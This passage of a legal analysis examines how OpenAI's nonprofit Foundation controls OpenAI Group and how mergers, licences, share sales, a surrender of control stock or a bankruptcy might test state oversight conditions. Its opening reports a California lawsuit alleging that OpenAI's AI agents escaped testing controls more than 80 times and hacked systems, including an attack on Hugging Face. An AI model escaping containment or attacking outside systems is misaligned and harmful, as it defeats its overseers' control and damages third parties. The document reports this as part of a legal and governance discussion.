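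Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after his subpoena. He accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

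The state blames a culture at OpenAI that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes this passage. OpenAI had described the Hugging Face attack as a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. Bonta rejected talk of "rogue" AI and called the attack a foreseeable result of the company's own decisions.

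The complaint's caption cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officers act to end a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The caption does not cite the charity supervision statute, and Bonta does not mention the memorandum or charity law when he introduces the state's case. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for California, is not among the lawyers named on the complaint.

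Naming the Foundation as a defendant does not by itself make this a case about nonprofit control. In his introduction, Bonta refers to the Foundation and OpenAI Group together as "OpenAI" and does not separately accuse the Foundation's directors of failing to supervise the company. He could make largely the same argument against an AI developer that is not controlled by a charity.

He had practical reasons to choose these laws. The state can prove that OpenAI misled the public by comparing the company's statements with what happened in its tests. For a breach of the mission-only safety rule, it would have to show what OpenAI's directors considered when they made a decision, or that they had made one at all. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach.

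One doubt about the conditions was whether an attorney general who had negotiated with OpenAI would take it to court. Bonta did so within four months of OpenAI's disclosure, and he sued the Foundation as well as the company. That makes it more believable that he would also sue over a sale.

But he can win this case without any ruling on who may control OpenAI Group. The court could order OpenAI to test its models more safely without interpreting "change of control", deciding whether surrendering the Class N stock requires notice, or determining when the Foundation's directors may approve a sale.

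The pace of the case also gives some idea of how hard it would be to respond to a sale. California sued 47 days after issuing its subpoena, more than twice the notice period for a change of control. The comparison is rough because a valid notice must include the material facts, while Bonta says OpenAI withheld much of what he asked for.

Evidence from the lawsuit could still lead to a case under the conditions. If internal records showed that directors let the tests continue because a delay would cost money, Bonta could argue that they broke the mission-only rule. If the records showed that nobody told the safety committee about the escapes, he could ask whether the Foundation's directors had taken enough care to supervise the company. He reserved all his rights in the memorandum, so suing under other laws first would not prevent him from bringing those claims.

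## What later deals would have to go through

No court has interpreted the Foundation's approval right or its notice duty, so the answers below are based on analysis of the documents, and a judge could reach different ones. The table assumes that the Foundation still holds its Class N stock when a deal begins.

| Deal | Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice to the states | What a state could do | Main uncertainty |
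|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A buyer acquires OpenAI Group by merger | Yes | Yes | Review the merger and sue to stop it | How the rules treat a merger of equals |
| 2. OpenAI Group sells or exclusively licenses its main models or data centers | Yes for a sale, probably for a license | Only if it is a change of control | Sue over the Foundation directors' duties | Whether losing the technology means losing control |
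| 3. An investor buys most of the ordinary shares | No | Probably not | Little, unless the Foundation helps the investor | How easily the investor could remove directors |
| 4. OpenAI Group buys a company with Class B stock | Usually no | Usually no | Ask about it at regular meetings | Whether Class B stock votes on directors |
| 5. A public offering sells ordinary shares | Not for the sale alone | Not for the sale alone | Examine changes to the certificate | Whether a new certificate would limit the Class N stock |
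| 6. The Foundation gives up its Class N stock | Its board decides | Probably yes | Sue over notice, price or the mission | Whether a surrender is a change of control |
| 7. A bankruptcy court sells OpenAI Group's assets | Unclear | Probably not | Object in the bankruptcy court | Whether the approval right would still count |

### A buyer acquires OpenAI Group

The Foundation would have to approve any merger that would give a buyer control of OpenAI Group before OpenAI Group signed it. The Foundation would also have to notify both states at least 21 days before approving. A state that wanted to stop the merger would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties.

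The Foundation could refuse any offer. Its board has no duty to take the best price, as Fortune (2025) pointed out during Musk's bid. Investors who wanted the premium might sue the Foundation, because Delaware law can impose duties on a controlling stockholder. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, doubted that such duties would constrain the Foundation much, since directors of a public benefit corporation may put other goals ahead of profit. In *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery also said that a controlling stockholder is generally free to vote against a change.

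Approving a merger would take more care, partly because of the Foundation's warrant. A merger in 2027 would come long before the warrant's fifteen-year mark, and OpenAI has not said what the Foundation would receive in that case. If directors let a buyer cancel the warrant for nothing, the Foundation could lose rights that it valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, even if it got a fair price for its ordinary stock.

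A merger of equals would be harder to classify. If OpenAI Group, valued at $852 billion, combined with an $800 billion company under a new parent, its stockholders would own about 52 percent of the parent. The merger would not be a deemed liquidation event under the venture capital association's model charter, because those stockholders would keep a majority.

If the parent had no Class N stock, the merger would still need the Foundation's approval, because the Foundation's approval right covers harmful changes to its rights made through a merger. The Foundation would also have to notify the states, because it would lose the power to choose the directors. If the parent recreated the Class N stock with identical powers, OpenAI Group could argue that neither the approval right nor the notice requirement applied.

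### OpenAI Group sells its technology and survives

The Foundation's approval right covers a "sale of material assets", and OpenAI Group's main models are certainly material. A license differs from a sale because OpenAI Group would still own the models. If OpenAI Group's certificate follows the model charter, an exclusive license of all its models would need approval, but a license of only the best one might not. A judge could still treat a permanent, exclusive license as a sale.

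A non-exclusive license would probably fall outside both terms, even if it let a rival take over most of the business. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the AI company Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive license to its models, and hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection survived as a much smaller company. If OpenAI Group made the same arrangement with a rival, the rival would get its models and the people who know how to improve them, and the deal might not need the Foundation's written approval.

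The Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve OpenAI Group's safety and security actions, and giving another company a copy of the model weights is a security action on any sensible reading. Unless its unpublished contract provides otherwise, the committee could therefore block a license that the Foundation's full board had no right to refuse.

The Foundation also has a contract giving it the right to use OpenAI Group's models and research. Under paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group cannot end that contract without the Foundation's written consent. Whatever the deal was called, a buyer that wanted exclusive use of the models would have to negotiate with the Foundation.

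If OpenAI Group pledged a data center as security for a loan, it might not need approval, because it would not have sold anything. If it later failed to repay, the lender could sell the data center without OpenAI Group signing a new sale agreement. It is unclear whether the Foundation could still object at that point, so its directors would do better to examine large secured loans before OpenAI Group takes them out.

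The states would be entitled to notice only if the deal was a change of control. They could make that case more easily for a sale of all the models than for a sale of a few data centers whose computing power OpenAI Group then rented back.

### An investor buys most of the shares

If the Foundation holds 22.3 percent of OpenAI Group, one investor could buy the other 77.7 percent from existing stockholders without the Foundation's consent. The investor would receive most of any dividends and could win almost any ordinary stockholder vote, but could not appoint a director.

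The investor might be able to remove some directors. Not For Private Gain reads the certificate as requiring two thirds of all stockholders' votes to remove a director. Fried and Reiter read it as requiring two thirds of the votes attached to shares the Foundation does not hold. If every ordinary share has one vote, an investor acting alone would need about 67 percent of the company on the first reading and 52 percent on the second. On the second reading, the Foundation also could not use its ordinary shares to protect a director.

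On either reading, the yearly limit of a third of the board would still apply. Fried and Reiter thought the removal power had "little bite", because the Foundation could immediately replace anyone the investor dismissed.

The investor would not need the Foundation's consent, so the notice duty probably would not apply. That would change if the investor wanted the Foundation to promise something, such as appointing directors from the investor's list. The investor would then have real influence over the board with the Foundation's agreement, and the states could argue that they should have been told first.

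The new stockholder might also be a government. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake, but has not said whether its own shares would be new or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to 5 percent of the new total, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3 to about 21.2 percent. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5 percent, its stake would fall to 17.3 percent, and it would give away stock worth about $42.6 billion.

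Neither version would affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, so neither would be a change of control. The second would raise a serious question under charity law, because the Foundation would pay for something that benefited every stockholder. The Foundation could answer that a gift to a government for a public purpose is charitable. A state would want to know what the government had promised to do with the shares, and why the other stockholders were not contributing.

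### OpenAI Group pays with Class B stock

In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, the hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, in a mostly stock deal worth about $6.5 billion. OpenAI Group could do the same on a far larger scale with Class B stock, because the Foundation's right to approve new voting stock doesn't cover Class B shares issued in an acquisition.

If OpenAI Group bought a chip company for $200 billion in Class B stock, at the March 2026 valuation, the sellers would own 19 percent of the enlarged OpenAI Group, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3 to about 18 percent. The Foundation would not need to approve the purchase or notify either state.

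The exception would be alarming without a safeguard that Fried and Reiter found. The certificate gives the Foundation a majority of the votes for directors as long as it owns one share of Class N stock, so the sellers could not use Class B stock to outvote it on the choice of directors, even if Class B shares carry votes.

A large enough purchase would need approval on other grounds. If OpenAI Group issued $1 trillion of stock to merge with a bigger company, that company's stockholders would own about 54 percent of the combined business. OpenAI Group's existing stockholders would lose their majority, so the merger would be a deemed liquidation event under the model charter's definition. But the Foundation could still choose every director, so it could reasonably say that control had not changed and that it owed the states no notice.

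### OpenAI Group sells shares to the public

If OpenAI Group only sold ordinary shares in the public offering it filed for in June 2026, that would not be a change of control, even if thousands of investors together bought more stock than the Foundation owns.

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq call a business a "controlled company" if one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. If Fried and Reiter describe the Class N stock correctly, OpenAI Group would meet that definition after the offering. Both exchanges exempt controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors, but the states' conditions would still require OpenAI Group to have one.

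The bigger risk is that OpenAI Group would rewrite its certificate for the offering, as companies commonly do. New investors could ask for a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a set number of years. Adding one to the Class N stock would materially reduce its rights, so the Foundation would have to approve the clause and notify both states first.

The states might get only that one notice. If the Foundation agreed in 2027 to a clause that took effect in 2034, the Class N powers would end in 2034 without anyone's further consent, so nothing would trigger a second notice. An attorney general who examined the offering would have to treat the sunset clause as a decision to give up control, even though the Foundation would keep those powers for another seven years.

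### The Foundation gives up its Class N stock

Investors might offer the Foundation a large sum to give up its Class N stock, but Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI cannot easily discard nonprofit control while two states regulate the Foundation.

The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its stock and does not list that decision among the changes that need notice. Whether the states would be entitled to advance notice depends partly on how the Foundation gave up the stock.

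| What the Foundation does | Who could then choose the directors | Is notice required? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the stock to a company or investor | The buyer, if the powers pass with the stock | Almost certainly |
| Transfers the stock to another charity | The other charity, if the powers pass with the stock | Almost certainly |
| Lets OpenAI Group buy and cancel the stock | The other stockholders | Probably |
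| Surrenders the stock for nothing | The other stockholders | Probably, but this is the hardest case for the states |

A sale or transfer would replace one controller with another, which is a change of control in any ordinary sense. It might also require an amendment to OpenAI Group's certificate. Fried and Reiter describe the majority of votes as belonging to the Foundation while it owns the stock. If only the Foundation can hold these powers, OpenAI Group would have to amend the certificate before a new owner could use them, and the Foundation would have to notify the states before agreeing to the amendment.

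If the stock were canceled, no new controller would replace the Foundation. The dispute would then be about what "change of control" and "consenting" mean.

### The case that a surrender needs no notice

The Foundation's lawyers would first argue from the wording that relinquishing the Class N stock doesn't require notice. Paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum mentions relinquishing the stock. Paragraph 19 mentions the stock again when it lists the changes that need notice, but it doesn't list relinquishment. If the two sides had wanted notice of that, the lawyers would say, they could have added it. Under paragraph 25, neither side can rely on an unwritten understanding to fill the gap.

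The Foundation must give notice before "consenting to" a change, which suggests that someone else has proposed it. A board that gives up its own property is making a decision rather than consenting to one. This argument is strongest if the Foundation surrenders its stock unprompted. If OpenAI Group bought the stock back, the Foundation would have consented to a contract.

Delaware case law also helps the Foundation. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the state's Supreme Court found a sale of control because power over Paramount would pass from its many public stockholders to one man, Sumner Redstone. The court distinguished this from mergers that leave control with a large and changing body of stockholders. If the Foundation surrendered its control, power would pass from one controller to many stockholders, the reverse of the Paramount deal.

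The Foundation might also avoid the rule on amendments. If other classes of stock already carry votes for directors, their holders could elect the board as soon as the Foundation lost its majority, without OpenAI Group amending its certificate.

### The case that it does

The states would answer that control of OpenAI Group changes when the Foundation loses it, regardless of who holds it next. Federal securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A surrender would end the Foundation's ability to replace the whole board.

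*Paramount* would not help the Foundation much, because the court was protecting stockholders from losing their chance at a premium. Stockholders rarely need that protection when a controller gives up its power, since they gain from it. The states wrote their conditions to protect a charity and the public, who would lose if the controller gave up its power. The same phrase can reasonably have a wider meaning in an agreement with a different purpose.

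The rest of paragraph 19 also favors the states, because it would be odd to require notice before the Foundation lost some Class N rights but not before it gave up all of them. Requiring notice would not contradict paragraph 2, because the Foundation's board would still make the decision after the 21 days.

The most practical argument for counting a surrender of the Class N stock is that companies could otherwise avoid both of the main safeguards by doing a merger in two steps. The Foundation's approval right over mergers lasts only while it holds the stock. Suppose it surrendered the stock on a Monday without notice, and OpenAI Group agreed on Tuesday to merge with a rival. The merger would no longer need the Foundation's approval, so the Foundation would have nothing to consent to and no duty to give notice. A court could treat steps planned together as one transaction, but the state would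 first have to find evidence of the plan.

Statements from 2025 support the states too. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business, and added, "That will not change." In September, it described the nonprofit's equity stake as "paired with" its "ongoing control". The Delaware Department of Justice said Jennings's notice right covers "significant changes in corporate governance", and this change would be a major one.

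The states have the better argument, although no court has ruled on it. Their argument is very strong if OpenAI Group pays for the stock or has a merger planned, and weaker if the Foundation acts alone and for its own reasons. California judges can consider evidence from outside a contract when its words reasonably allow more than one meaning. Drafts of the memorandum might show whether anyone proposed to list a surrender, and why the final version left it out.

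A sensible board would give notice anyway. Waiting 21 days would do the Foundation very little harm. If it acted in secret and a judge later decided that notice was due, the states would have a simple claim against it, and its reasons for acting would look worse.

### What the Foundation's directors would owe either way

Even if the Foundation had no duty to warn the states, its directors would still have to act with loyalty and care and in support of the mission. These duties make it especially hard for them to give up the Foundation's stock for nothing.

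If ending the Foundation's control raised OpenAI Group's value by 5 percent, because investors no longer expected the company to sacrifice profit, the gain at the March 2026 valuation would be $42.6 billion. The Foundation would receive about $9.5 billion of that through its ordinary shares, and the other stockholders would receive $33.1 billion. If the Foundation surrendered the stock for free, it would be giving private investors more than the $25 billion it has promised for health and for protection against AI's risks. Charity law forbids such a gift unless the directors can show that the investors' gain was incidental to something that served the mission.

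Payment would solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI Group paid the Foundation, the Foundation would bear some of the cost because it partly owns the company. With a 22.3 percent stake, it would gain only about $15.5 billion from a $20 billion payment. To capture the whole gain in the example above, it would have to charge $42.6 billion.

The directors could not rely on insiders to set the price. In February 2025, Fortune reported that Altman had suggested paying around half of what Musk's group offered for the nonprofit's assets. Each side stood to gain from the figure it chose, so the two figures don't establish the right price, but a board that consulted only one side could be off by tens of billions of dollars.

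Even a perfect price might not make a deal lawful. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued in an open letter that removing the nonprofit's control would contradict its certificate of incorporation and so be ultra vires (beyond the corporation's legal powers). If a court agreed, the directors could not defend the deal by showing that they had acted honestly and studied it carefully, because the business judgment rule protects only decisions that a board has the power to make.

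That argument became harder for California to make in October 2025, when it accepted that the board might one day relinquish the stock. Bonta could hardly claim now that the board can never do so, but he could still argue that paragraph 2 settles who decides but not which reasons are good enough.

Some transfers of control might be justified. The Foundation could give the stock to a new charity whose directors had no ties to OpenAI Group, which would answer the main criticism of the present boards. It could also transfer control to a safer project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, as the Charter's promise to assist such a project might require. Either way, control would pass to someone with a duty to the public, or at least a better safety record. Giving control to ordinary stockholders would be much harder to justify, because they would have no duty to the mission.

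The process would matter as much as the reason, because most of the Foundation's directors would be deciding whether to free themselves from supervision. If a separate committee of Christiano and Kolter considered the surrender, it would need its own lawyers and bankers, and real freedom to refuse.

If the Foundation surrendered the stock improperly, a court might be able to undo the surrender, because OpenAI Group could issue a replacement share far more easily than two merged companies could separate. But this remedy would become less realistic once outsiders had bought stock believing the Foundation had given up control, so a state would have to sue within weeks.

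### A bankruptcy court sells the assets

OpenAI Group has made large spending commitments, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services, so it could conceivably fail. Filing for bankruptcy is not among the six acts that need the Foundation's approval. The Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors before they filed, but if the company had run out of money, the new directors would face the same choice.

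A company that files for bankruptcy normally stays in charge of its business and can sell its assets if a judge finds a sound business reason. Judges do not usually require a stockholder vote. OpenAI Group could argue that the Foundation's approval right no longer applies for the same reason, while the Foundation would reply that the certificate still governs the company. No court has considered a right quite like this one. A judge would probably be reluctant to let a stockholder block a sale that would pay creditors, especially if the stockholder's shares had become worthless.

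The Foundation might keep its power over the board for a while in a bankruptcy. In *In re Johns-Manville* (1986), a federal appeals court held that stockholders can usually still elect directors during a bankruptcy, but it suggested that they could lose that right if the company is insolvent.

If the bankruptcy judge ordered a sale without the Foundation's consent, the Foundation would have no duty to notify the states. They would find out anyway, because a bankruptcy of this size would be public and the court rules normally require that creditors get 21 days' notice of a major sale. Either attorney general could ask to be heard, but would have to act quickly, since a completed sale to an honest buyer is very difficult to undo on appeal.

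California has already lost arguments of this kind. Verity Health System, a nonprofit that ran six hospitals in the state, filed for bankruptcy in August 2018. In 2015, the attorney general had approved a change in its management on conditions that included keeping services open. Verity wanted to sell two of the hospitals to Santa Clara County for $235 million. Attorney General Xavier Becerra argued that the county would have to honor the 2015 conditions.

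In December 2018, Judge Ernest Robles ruled against Becerra. Bankruptcy law lets a debtor sell property free of other people's "interests" in it when certain tests are met, and the judge held that the state's conditions counted as such an interest. Becerra appealed but could not get the sale paused, and the county took over the hospitals in March 2019.

The state and Verity fought again over Verity's other four hospitals, which Strategic Global Management had agreed to buy for $610 million. Becerra consented in September 2019, but added conditions that the buyer had not accepted. The judge ruled the next month that Verity could sell without the extra conditions. Verity and the state then agreed on an order for the sale, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

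The buyer failed to complete the purchase that December, and Verity closed one of the hospitals, St. Vincent in Los Angeles, in January 2020. New buyers took over the rest later that year, after Becerra approved those sales with conditions. California therefore obtained commitments from the eventual buyers even though it had lost in court.

The Verity rulings do not bind other judges, and the OpenAI conditions work differently. In Verity, California had attached its conditions to the hospitals and could refuse consent to a sale. In OpenAI's case, California's agreement is with the Foundation, and the state cannot refuse consent. A buyer of OpenAI Group's models would hardly need a judge to free the models from the memorandum, because it does not bind whoever owns them.

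OpenAI Group would also have fewer obligations than Verity did. The Bankruptcy Code requires a charity that sells property in bankruptcy to follow the state laws that govern such transfers. California could at least invoke that rule against Verity, which was a charity, but the rule does not cover OpenAI Group because it is a for-profit company. The rule would help the states only if the Foundation itself went bankrupt, and creditors cannot force a charity into bankruptcy.

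Investors could not use bankruptcy simply to get rid of the Foundation, because a court in Delaware would dismiss the case unless OpenAI Group was in financial distress. In *In re LTL Management* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware dismissed the bankruptcy of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary because it was not in financial distress.

The Foundation might be no better off if creditors reorganized OpenAI Group instead of selling its assets. Their plan could cancel the existing stock, including the Class N share. The Bankruptcy Code requires a reorganized company's certificate to prohibit nonvoting stock and to distribute voting power appropriately among the classes, so a judge might not accept a new share that let one holder choose the whole board.

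The Foundation could try to buy the models itself and keep them under the mission. But nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI Group stock, which would be worth little or nothing by the time of the auction.
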